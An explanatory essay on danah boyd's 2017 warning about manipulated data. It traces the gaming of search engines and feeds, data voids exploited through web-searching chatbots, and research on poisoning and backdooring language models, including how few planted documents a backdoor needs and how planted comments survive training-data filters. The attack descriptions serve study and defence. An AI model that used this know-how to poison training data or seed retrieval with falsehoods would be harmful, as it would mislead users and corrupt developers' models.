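# danah boyd's "Your Data Is Being Manipulated" and the gaming of data-driven systems

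## What did danah boyd warn of in 2017?

"Your Data Is Being Manipulated" is a keynote talk that the American technology scholar danah boyd (who writes her name in lower case) gave in New York in September 2017. It is about gaming, which means exploiting how a system counts signals or selects data in order to change its output. People had gamed search engines and social media for years. boyd warned that some of them were becoming interested in training data, the examples a machine learning model learns from, and that the companies collecting those examples were unprepared for this.

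boyd studied computer science and then retrained under anthropologists, according to Data & Society's *danah boyd*, a short biography. In 2013 she founded Data & Society, a research institute that studies the role of data-driven technology in society. At the time of the talk she was also a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and she is now a professor of communication at Cornell University. Both halves of her training show in the talk. She could follow the technical literature on attacks against models, but much of what she knew about manipulators came from years of watching them, teenagers included.

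boyd was speaking to the people she wanted to change, and by "you" she meant those who choose what a model learns from. The Strata Data Conference was a trade event for people who build products from data, including analysts, engineers, executives and investors, according to O'Reilly's *About Strata Data Conference*. The publisher O'Reilly Media held the first one in California in 2011, for about 1,400 people, and a year later partnered with Cloudera, which sells software for handling very large data sets. BigDATAwire's *Strata Data Conference Kicks Off in New York* (2017) reported that the organisers expected more than 6,000 people at that year's New York edition.

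The talk came ten months after the 2016 US presidential election, and boyd had written about manipulation in between. On 5 January 2017, Data & Society published six essays on media, technology and politics. In a note for Boing Boing's *Six essays on media, technology and politics from Data & Society* (2017), boyd described a new kind of propaganda, "networked, decentralized, and internet-savvy". Her lead essay, "Hacking the Attention Economy", begins with the teenage hackers of the 1990s, who broke into the computers of big institutions to show that they could. Digital Humanities Now's *Hacking the Attention Economy* reprints that opening. Trolls had long manipulated the media in the same spirit, but boyd wrote, in a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Links for 2017-01-07* (2017), that the scale, coordination and aim had changed, and that many now sought power.

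The January essay was about journalists and the platforms they watch. In a September interview, Carnegie Council's *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* (2017), boyd added data as a target, listing "the vulnerabilities of manipulation of data" among the hard problems ahead. She also placed the election in a longer history of manipulation. Americans had manipulated the census since the first one in 1790, she said, and the political campaigns she had seen form online began with people playing with systems, with no foreign government behind them.

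### Where an attacker can reach a system

A machine learning model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it training data, such as labelled photographs or sentences with a word missing. For each example, the software compares the model's answer with the correct one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough of these steps, the numbers capture whatever patterns the examples contained. Because the model learns to recognise a stop sign from pictures, without anyone writing a rule for it, anyone who can add pictures to the training data can influence what it learns.

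Search engines and social media feeds also depend on what the public does from day to day, because they rank items by actions such as linking, liking or reviewing. Google's original method, PageRank, treats a link to a page as a vote for it, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. Feeds work similarly, using likes, comments and clicks instead of links. The designers assume that people link to a page or like a post because they find it useful or enjoyable, but a link made for another reason still counts as a vote.

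Suppose the owner of a bad restaurant wants a better online reputation. The owner can attack at four points, and the attacks differ in cost and in how long they last.

The signals that a live system counts are the easiest target. If a restaurant owner buys a few hundred five-star reviews, the restaurant climbs the rankings of a review site. The bought reviews don't change any model, and the restaurant drops again if the site discounts them.

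The owner can also target the pages that a system retrieves. A web-searching chatbot fetches pages when someone asks it a question and writes its answer from them, so the owner publishes an article on the town's best restaurants and ranks their own first. This works as long as the article stays up and the chatbot keeps finding it.

Attacking the training data takes more patience. The owner posts praise on many forums, hoping that a developer will include the posts in the next training set. This is called data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The owner has to guess which sites the developer will use and what the developer will discard. If the owner guesses right, deleting the posts afterwards won't fix the model, because it has already learned from them.

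Finally, someone can manipulate a single input to a trained model. If the review site uses a model to catch fake reviews, the owner can reword one fake until it gets past. This is called an evasion attack, and it doesn't change the training data or how the model treats other reviews.

Security researchers make most of these distinctions too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they happen, and so separates poisoning from evasion. For generative systems it adds indirect prompt injection, a more aggressive use of retrieved material in which the attacker hides instructions in a page or document that the model will read. Its index of attacks has no entry for the gaming of live signals, which has a separate, older history in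 search engine optimisation, the trade of getting pages to rank higher.

boyd did not separate the four. She spoke of "data" throughout, and moved from bought likes to poisoned training sets to doctored images in a few minutes. For a keynote that is forgivable. But proof that one kind of attack works is not proof that another does, and the warning has to be checked point by point.

### From pranks to training sets

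boyd (2017) opened with Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who in 1998 proposed PageRank as a cure for junk in search results. It was a good idea, she said, and it did not stop anyone; Google's rise only made the manipulators more sophisticated. Her first example was a campaign in 2003 to attach an obscene meaning to Senator Rick Santorum's name. The first part of the talk proper, "Gaming the System", carries the history on to social media, with the "rickrolling" prank and the Pizzagate conspiracy story.

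These cases have little in common politically, but boyd chose them because each gave somebody practice at manipulating these systems. People who pushed a twenty-year-old pop song back up the charts for a laugh learned how to make things spread, and the technique worked just as well for people with a cause. Five dollars was enough to buy followers, likes or comments on almost every major site. Some manipulators did not need fake engagement. The troll known as weev, for example, used Twitter's own advertising tools to show white supremacist messages to people concerned with social justice, without triggering any of the company's protections. boyd called all of these "fairly manual attacks of algorithmic systems" and said that this was about to change.

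The second part of the talk, "Vulnerable Training Sets", covers this change. Researchers and companies wanted more and newer data than the standard collections held. Many took it from Reddit and Twitter, which let outside programs download posts in bulk, and used the posts to build models that detect depression, rank news or hold a conversation. Developers were therefore collecting training data from the same sites where manipulators had been practising, and this overlap connects the first part of the talk to the second. A group able to flood Twitter with posts could, in principle, influence any model that learned from Twitter.

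boyd first set aside a different problem that her audience would have had in mind. All data is biased, she said, because it reflects the people who produced it. Others at the conference dealt with unfairness at length. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, used her keynote to attack scoring systems that are widespread, secret and unfair to individuals. One such system put New York teachers at risk of being denied tenure because of a formula their principal was not allowed to see. BigDATAwire's *Who Controls Our Algorithmic Future?* (2017) covered both keynotes. O'Neil criticized the people who build the systems and decide what counts as success, while boyd worried about outsiders and told the audience that they needed to think about "what it means to deal with security in a data driven world".

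The difference has practical consequences, which are clearer in boyd's Carnegie Council interview. Using drug policing as an example, she said that American police arrest Black people for drug offences out of all proportion to their part in using and selling drugs, so a model trained on arrest records will direct police back to the same people. No one made those arrests to mislead a model. The records cover past conduct and don't change while an analyst works on them, so an analyst who knows how they are skewed can try to correct for it. For hiring data, boyd described work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, who reweighted the records so that a model would pick up signs of good performance unconnected with gender or race.

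Manipulators adapt to what developers do. boyd described planted material as the work of "people who are trying to guess what you'll do". They move to another forum when a developer drops one, and they change a word's spelling when the developer bans it. A correction that would resolve a case of bias therefore only prompts them to try something else.

Bias and manipulation are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition, because they differ in intent and data sets don't record intent. One of boyd's examples of bias was Latanya Sweeney's finding that Google showed adverts about criminal records beside names common among Black Americans, which boyd attributed to the clicks of ordinary users. A few hundred people who had agreed to click on those adverts could have left much the same trace in the logs. boyd offered no method for distinguishing the two, which a company would need in order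 to treat them differently.

boyd gave little evidence in the talk that anyone was already tampering with training data. She said that she was watching "countless actors" try out ways to do it while staying below the radar, but she named none of them and described no incident. The one experiment she cited in support, in which researchers altered a picture of a stop sign so that a model classified it as a yield sign, was an evasion attack and involved no tampering with training data. Her long record of observing such groups gives her claim some weight, but no one in the room could check it.

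The third part, "Building Technical Antibodies", is about why the industry was unprepared. boyd compared the situation with ordinary computer security, which many companies had neglected for decades until breaches reached the news. She partly blamed the "perpetual beta", the habit of releasing unfinished products and letting the public find the faults, which she said was about fifteen years old. In her view, in-house testers had looked for bugs but also brought an attacker's way of thinking into the design, so the public is a poor substitute for them when some of its members are attackers.

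Outsiders who found a weakness also had no incentive or way to report it privately, so companies tended to hear about it from journalists. boyd mentioned reporters who had tricked platforms into advertising to neo-Nazis, probably referring to a test from that same September. ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters* describes how reporters paid Facebook $30 to promote three posts to people its system had listed under interests such as "Jew hater". Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes. An algorithm had created the categories, and Facebook removed them only after the reporters called.

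boyd's remedies follow from this diagnosis. She wanted companies to attack their own systems during development, audit their data sets, monitor their models after release and invite well-meaning trolls to look for holes.

### Five claims that can be tested

Much of the talk is exhortation, but it contains five claims that evidence can support or undermine.

1. People will game any public signal that a product uses. boyd said that companies relying on likes, comments or reviews already knew this. Taken literally, a single valuable signal that nobody had ever gamed would refute it. It is more useful to ask how much a given signal costs to game and how far the gaming moves the results.

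2. The networks that manipulated search engines and social media are turning to training data. There are two assertions here, that somebody is trying and that it is the same people. Propaganda that drifts into a training set because a developer copied half the web supports neither. Evidence of a plan would.

3. Filtering cannot remove what they plant. Most engineers who used Reddit or Twitter data thought they could clean it, and boyd's answer was "I can promise you it's not" possible. If she meant only that some planted text will always slip through, hardly anyone would disagree. The claim has force if the remainder is enough to change a model's behaviour, so the quantity to measure is how little poison a model needs.

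4. Successful data injection was in 2017 mostly confined to research, but it would spread. boyd set no date. The forecast comes true when planted data changes the behaviour of a product that ordinary people use, and a laboratory demonstration, however striking, does not count towards it.

5. The technology industry had lost the habit of adversarial testing. This is a claim about history, and boyd gave no figures for it. It implies that companies once had the habit, which may be true of firms that shipped software on discs and is much less obvious for machine learning, where there was little earlier practice to lose.

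## How are search engines, feeds and chatbots gamed?

### Links as votes

The cost of gaming a signal depends on how the system counts it, and for links the original formula is public. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), gave each page A a score, its PageRank:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, so a page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, sets how much of its score a page can pass on through links. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts from rough values and recalculates until they settle. For 26 million pages, this took a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

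A page that nobody links to scores 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If it has a single outgoing link, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. If the restaurant owner puts up 100 such pages, each linking only to the restaurant's site, the site scores 0.15 + 100 × 0.1275 = 12.9. That is nearly thirteen times the average, because the formula as printed makes scores average about one, although Brin and Page wrote that they add up to one. If the restaurant's site has only one outgoing link, that link passes on as much as 86 of the empty pages do.

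The scheme works because every page gets a score of 0.15 even if no other page links to it. Brin and Page noticed that a search engine could give this score to only a few chosen pages, which would leave the 100 empty pages with no score to pass on. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to deliberately mislead the system. It would stop the restaurant owner, but it would do much less to stop real people from all linking to the same page if their websites have links from respected pages.

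Google bombing, in which people coordinate links to make a page rank high for a word or name they chose, also depends on the text of the links. Brin and Page treated the words of a link as describing the page it points to, because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. The page can therefore rank for the linkers' words.

The campaign against Senator Rick Santorum used both effects. After he compared homosexuality to bestiality and paedophilia in 2003, the columnist Dan Savage asked readers how to "memorialize the scandal", as boyd recounted. A website published an obscene definition of "santorum", and many people linked to it with that word as the link text. Each link raised the page's score and tied the page to the word. By 2010 the site had over 13,000 incoming links, compared with about 5,000 for Santorum's own site, and it was still Google's top result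 for his name in early 2012. By then Google had defused other Google bombs, including one that led searches for "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography.

The search analyst Danny Sullivan denied that the Santorum case was a Google bomb. He argued that people who searched for "miserable failure" got a page about something else, whereas Savage's site really did define the word people had searched for. He had a point, and it makes gaming harder to filter out, because thousands of people sincerely wanted that page to come first and PageRank was built to count such preferences.

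### Feeds and recommendations

A quicker version of the same attack works on trending lists. These lists typically rank phrases by how fast their use is growing, since a ranking by total use would hardly change from day to day. A few thousand people who post the same phrase within an hour can push it above the topic of a much larger conversation spread over a week.

Recommenders that compare users can be gamed with fake profiles. To guess whether someone will like a film, the software finds people who rated other films similarly and averages their ratings of this one. In the early 2000s, computer scientists studied an attack they called "shilling", in which the attacker creates fake profiles, uses them to rate well-known films much as ordinary users do, and gives top marks to the film being promoted. The ordinary ratings make the fakes look like good matches for real people. If twenty real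 matches gave a film two stars on average and ten fakes give it five, the predicted rating rises from two to three.

These attacks take coordination and some understanding of how the system works. boyd thought people had learned both from pranks such as rickrolling, in which a misleading link opens the video of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". She saw the same skills in Pizzagate, the false 2016 story that senior Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. She did not trace any individuals from the prank to the conspiracy story, so her evidence better supports a shared technique than shared participants.

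Pizzagate's promoters used fake accounts on several platforms to put questions, blog posts and videos in front of journalists. By boyd's account, even a denial from the journalists helped the promoters, because it carried the story to a large audience, and people who distrusted the press took it as a sign that there was something to hide. Some of these people then investigated for themselves, usually by typing the story's key words into a search engine.

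### Searches with nothing to find

It took thousands of links to outrank a senator's official website, but a single page may be enough to top the results for a term nobody has written about. In 2004 a company offered prizes to whoever could reach the top of Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web before the contest. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes how professional optimisers flooded the web with the phrase but lost to a blogger, Anil Dash. He wrote one post and asked his readers to link to it, and the post was still first fifteen years later.

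By 2016 people with worse intentions had taken an interest in search terms that returned few results. boyd was reading forums whose members discussed how to "pwn", or defeat, Google by capturing terms that few people used. Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups do it. New brands had always picked unusual names so that they could dominate the search results for them. These groups, boyd recalled in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), instead created many pages around a term, so that a curious searcher would find a large body of material. Golebiewski used "data void" to mean a search term for which little or no reliable content exists.

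*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrated the weakness with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the front page held mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and did a little optimisation could have reached the front page. Manipulators need only get that far, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next page.

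Golebiewski and boyd's gravest case was Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Roof wrote in a manifesto that he had searched Google for "black on white crime" and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Hardly anyone outside such groups used the phrase on a website. The manifesto is Roof's own account and can't establish that the search led him to kill, but Golebiewski and boyd confirmed that the front-page results for the phrase were very bad. When news coverage of the murders improved the results, white nationalists moved to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

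The 2018 report distinguished three kinds of data void, one of which involved no manipulator. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of white men because of who holds such jobs, how photo agencies label their pictures and what users click on. In October 2019, Golebiewski and boyd published a longer report under the same title, with five types. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) retell the 2019 report's examples of the last three types in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*.

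| Type of void | How it opens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Searches for a name jump before reporters have published anything reliable | "Sutherland Springs", a Texas town where a gunman attacked a church in 2017 |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators build pages around a phrase and then push it into wide use | "Crisis actors", a name for shooting survivors and bereaved parents that implies they are faking |
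| Outdated terms | Reliable writers drop a term that people still look up | "Social justice", where hostile writing about "social justice warriors" displaced activists' own material |
| Fragmented concepts | Two wordings for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" during the scandal of 2018 |
| Problematic queries | Reliable writers avoid the loaded wording that a searcher uses | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

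After the Sutherland Springs shooting, the manipulators had only hours to work. They posted the town's name, and then the gunman's, alongside the word "Antifa" on Twitter and Reddit, because search engines fall back on those sites when they have no better results. They also used fake accounts to ask journalists whether the gunman had links to the left. "Antifa" soon appeared among search engines' autocomplete suggestions, which are based on other people's searches. A journalist noticed the campaign and wrote a critical article about it, which Newsweek ran under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut the headline off after "Murders", so Newsweek appeared to be making the manipulators' claim itself.

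A strategic new term can remain available to manipulators for years, whereas a breaking-news void closes once reporters catch up. The Assembly Fellowship (2020), a Harvard programme on disinformation, noted that "crisis actor" was an ordinary expression in emergency training. Conspiracy theorists gave it another meaning after the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012 and built up pages around it. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked a surviving student, David Hogg, about the theory so that Hogg could deny it. Nieman Lab reports that other programmes picked up the phrase and searches for it spiked. Because almost no news coverage used those words, the conspiracy pages came up first. Nobody measured how many searchers were convinced. The episode shows how the boomerang that boyd described in 2017 can work in practice, when a denial prompts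 people to search for a term and they find pages that manipulators have already prepared.

### Chatbots that read the results

Someone who looks up an obscure term in a search engine sees a list of results, and an odd mixture of forums and unknown blogs is a hint that little reliable material exists. A web-searching chatbot fetches the same pages but turns them into a few fluent paragraphs, so the reader no longer sees that hint.

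At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, who produces propaganda for the Kremlin, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, quotes the remark as evidence of LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb it in training or retrieve it when answering. Her main example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news and employs Sadeghi as an editor, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact in 33% of their answers.

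Half a year later Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had published neither its full list of prompts nor its rules for scoring answers. They also said it had chosen obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI companies a feed of debunked claims to use as a filter.

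Their own test used 13 prompts. They took five from NewsGuard, wrote three about widely debunked claims, and based the other five closely on details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. On one day in April 2025 they put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four, or 8%, linked to Pravda sites, and nearly all of those came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about ten presented Pravda as one source among "conflicting reports".

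All 34 answers with Pravda links came from the ten narrow prompts, and none came from the 96 attempts with the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the links resulted from data voids rather than successful grooming, because grooming should have produced them across every kind of question.

Neither percentage is a good measure of the risk to an ordinary user, because both tests started from known falsehoods and no one outside the companies knows how often people ask about those. The two groups also used different prompts, chatbots and scoring, which explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Thirteen prompts is a very small sample, even if each is repeated many times, and the researchers called their study preliminary. The two sides largely agree on where chatbots fail. Sadeghi also found that they did well on heavily reported events, such as the massacre in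 Bucha, and badly where coverage was thin.

An audit from October 2025 doesn't fully fit either account. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports on 300 answers that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, collected in five languages. The questions concerned the war in Ukraine and covered heavily reported subjects such as NATO and peace talks, yet 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian conclusion. A request for sources on, say, Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks narrows a widely covered subject to one that few reliable outlets write about. Only two links in the whole set led to the Pravda network. The institute counted citations but did not score whether the answers endorsed them.

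### Making the void as well as filling it

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations. The contrast works if voids arise only through neglect, in which case a chatbot cites Pravda on Armenian laboratories for lack of other sources. But a manipulator can also create a void by inventing a subject. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. No newspaper could have covered him beforehand, so the first people to look him up found mainly the invented story, and several chatbots repeated it.

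Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids. They doubted that Pravda was doing so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a fair argument about the operators' intent, but a weaker one about the effect, because a network that publishes on everything will also cover subjects that others have left out, and search engines will tend to surface its pages there. One would therefore expect bulk publishing that works through retrieval to produce links only on obscure questions.

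Guerra and colleagues tested the deliberate version in a 2026 experiment. They made up 56 harmless falsehoods across the five types of void and published a web page for each. One page explained why the small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were all painted red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the researchers had invented. Twenty-five days after launch, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every falsehood in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical) and collected 504 answers.

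The whole study cost $1,080, and the planted material appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. The chatbot used the material and linked to the page in 144 of these, used it without a link in five, and only listed the page as a source in seven. The 15 pages on new websites that the researchers had not submitted to Google never appeared, and the rate without them was 42%. Breaking-news voids were the easiest to exploit and problematic queries the hardest.

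The material appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, but sceptical questions were more likely to get a warning. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 26.8% carried some caution, such as a remark that the claim was unconfirmed. By the study's counts, the share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones, so people who asked neutrally were the least likely to be told that the answer relied on one unknown website.

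The 31% applies to people who already have the manipulator's term in mind. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had planted the term in a parents' forum or a chat group, and they tested only what happened after a user typed it in. They also didn't compare voids with well-covered subjects. On the other hand, they used only one page for each void, and a network such as Pravda could supply dozens that appear to confirm one another.

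The researchers in the experiment had invented their falsehoods only weeks before, so even the five answers without a link must have drawn on pages that the chatbots had just retrieved. When a chatbot in the Pravda audits repeats a claim without giving a source, the claim may have come from a search or from the model's training data, because Pravda's articles have been online for much longer.

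## Was the warning about training data right?

### The two studies in the talk

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes the stop-sign experiment that boyd cited. The researchers altered the picture so slightly that people still saw an ordinary stop sign. They also attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They could reach these models only after training had finished, and could only send inputs and read the labels returned.

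They used those labels to train a substitute model. Because they knew everything about the substitute, they could work out which small changes to an image would fool it. They then sent the changed images to the original model. The two models had similar boundaries between categories, so most of the images fooled both. MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the changed images, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%. A developer who had checked every training image by hand would have been just as exposed to these evasion attacks.

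boyd's example of biased data needs a correction. She said that when Latanya Sweeney looked up common Black and white names on Google, "only black names produced ads for criminal justice products". Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, in fact compared rates. She searched for 2,184 full names on google.com and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's adverts. Most of the differences she reported concern Instant Checkmate, a company that sells background checks. On Reuters, 60% of its adverts beside black-identifying names mentioned an arrest, against 48% beside white-identifying names. On google.com, 92% and 80% suggested one.

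boyd's version is more accurate for google.com than it appears from those percentages, because Instant Checkmate's adverts rarely appeared there beside white-identifying names. Dividing Sweeney's counts by the number of names she searched gives an arrest advert for about 40% of the black-identifying names and 4% of the white-identifying ones. Sweeney recorded which adverts appeared but not clicks, so her counts can't confirm boyd's explanation that users' clicks caused the difference.

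### What specialists already knew

Better evidence for the warning existed in 2017. In their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from emails already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The filter scores words by how often they appear in spam, so training it on spam padded with ordinary words makes it more likely to mark legitimate mail as spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The researchers also found a way to stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

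*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that a single bad training example can raise a model's error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A support vector machine separates two categories by placing a boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples on each side. The boundary depends on those few examples, so one bad example in the right place can move it. The researchers trained a model on 100 handwritten digits to tell two numerals apart, such as 7 and 1. They then added one mislabeled digit and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase the model's errors.

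The training set had only a hundred examples, and the attack assumed someone who knew all of them, which Biggio and colleagues admitted was generally unrealistic. But they also wrote that attackers who can rarely get into a company's training database can still supply new data when the company collects it from the web, as makers of malware detectors do.

A month before the talk, Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which included an experiment with stop signs that supports boyd's argument. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first case of poisoning in a deep neural network. Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images, so that the finished model misread signs with a sticker and behaved normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor, a hidden behaviour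 that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. However, the attacker Gu and colleagues had in mind was a dishonest contractor who trains the model for a customer and has far more control than a stranger posting on Reddit.

In a famous incident outside research, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Some of those users were coordinating, and many did it for fun, so the incident fits boyd's description of manipulators better than any laboratory study does. She did not mention it in the talk, although she worked for Microsoft. Tay is weaker evidence about training data than its reputation suggests, because some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, and it is unclear how much of the rest Tay had learned.

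Specialists had known for about a decade that training data could be poisoned. They had mostly asked what an attacker could do with a given share of the data, and they had in mind attackers such as spammers and malware authors. boyd added a different kind of attacker, the loose networks that had practised on search engines and social media. boyd also pointed out that these networks could reach training data through public sources, which developers wrongly believed they could clean.

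### How much poison a model needs

By 2023 developers were training language models on text copied from much of the web, and Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter some of it. Many data sets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents from those addresses. If the owner of a listed site lets its registration lapse, someone else can buy the address and change what later developers download. Carlini and colleagues also argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set for language models.

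That looked like more than enough, because Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of a model's training text. But to poison 0.1% of the text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens, or roughly two thousand novels. If attackers always needed a fixed share, models would become harder to poison as their training sets grew.

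Souly and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then a long run of random tokens. They trained 72 models in all, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

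The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues think this may offset the extra clean text. The trigger probably matters too. An invented phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. It is harder to make a model describe a famous politician negatively, because the clean text will contain thousands of other passages about the same person. Similarly, capturing an unused search term is easier than outranking a senator's own website.

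The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. It spread no false claims, and a user who never typed the trigger would never notice it. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. They also tested more purposeful backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German and another that made Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. In these tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But the attack on harmful requests assumed access to the data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, and a stranger can't reach that data by posting on the web.

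The same later stage may remove a backdoor that came from the web. After training a model on web text, developers train it further on example conversations and on refusing dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive this further training. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, but Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors persisted through later training. The largest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 documents to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

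### Can developers clean the data?

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters, and boyd thought developers were overconfident about those filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) is the closest test of her claim. It estimated how often a comment planted on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set.

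They split the journey into three steps and multiplied the probabilities. The page first needs a comment section. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training sets, they detected comments on 3.4%. The comment must then survive the software that reduces a page to plain text, and 71.9% did. The last step was the set of filters used for Dolma 3, a recent version of Dolma. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of pages, a language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality score passed 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5%. The whole calculation is:

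0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of crawled pages would therefore carry a planted comment into the training set, and an attacker who wanted 250 surviving documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Nearly all of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. But when Graf and colleagues counted comment systems in a related sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker had to skip the rest, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and think automated posting could reach that many.

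The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, and they tested posting only on test sites they ran themselves. Their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which would delete some planted comments on real sites.

The comparison between planted and ordinary comments matters more for boyd's claim about cleaning. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, at similar rates, and an attacker can make up for that loss by posting more. This supports boyd against the engineers who expected to remove all problematic content.

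The evidence gives less support to boyd's picture of attackers who study the filters and adapt. Graf and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time how earlier versions had fared against the published filters. The rewritten comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering. Buying adverts, which had worked for weev on Twitter, failed completely as a way to get text into training data, because the advertiser's text doesn't appear in the page text that crawlers collect.

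Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the kind of gibberish used to arrive at the figure of 250 survived in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. The figure of 190,000 pages is only a rough guide, because it combines a survival rate for readable comments averaging 37.5 words with a threshold for gibberish documents averaging 1,680 tokens.

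Readable opinions get through more easily, but they seem to have less effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text poisoned with invented exchanges favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model, given new comparisons, rated the attacker's answer as more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. Without poisoning, the largest model did so 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The table shows how much poisoning raised this rate, before and after instruction tuning (further training on example conversations).

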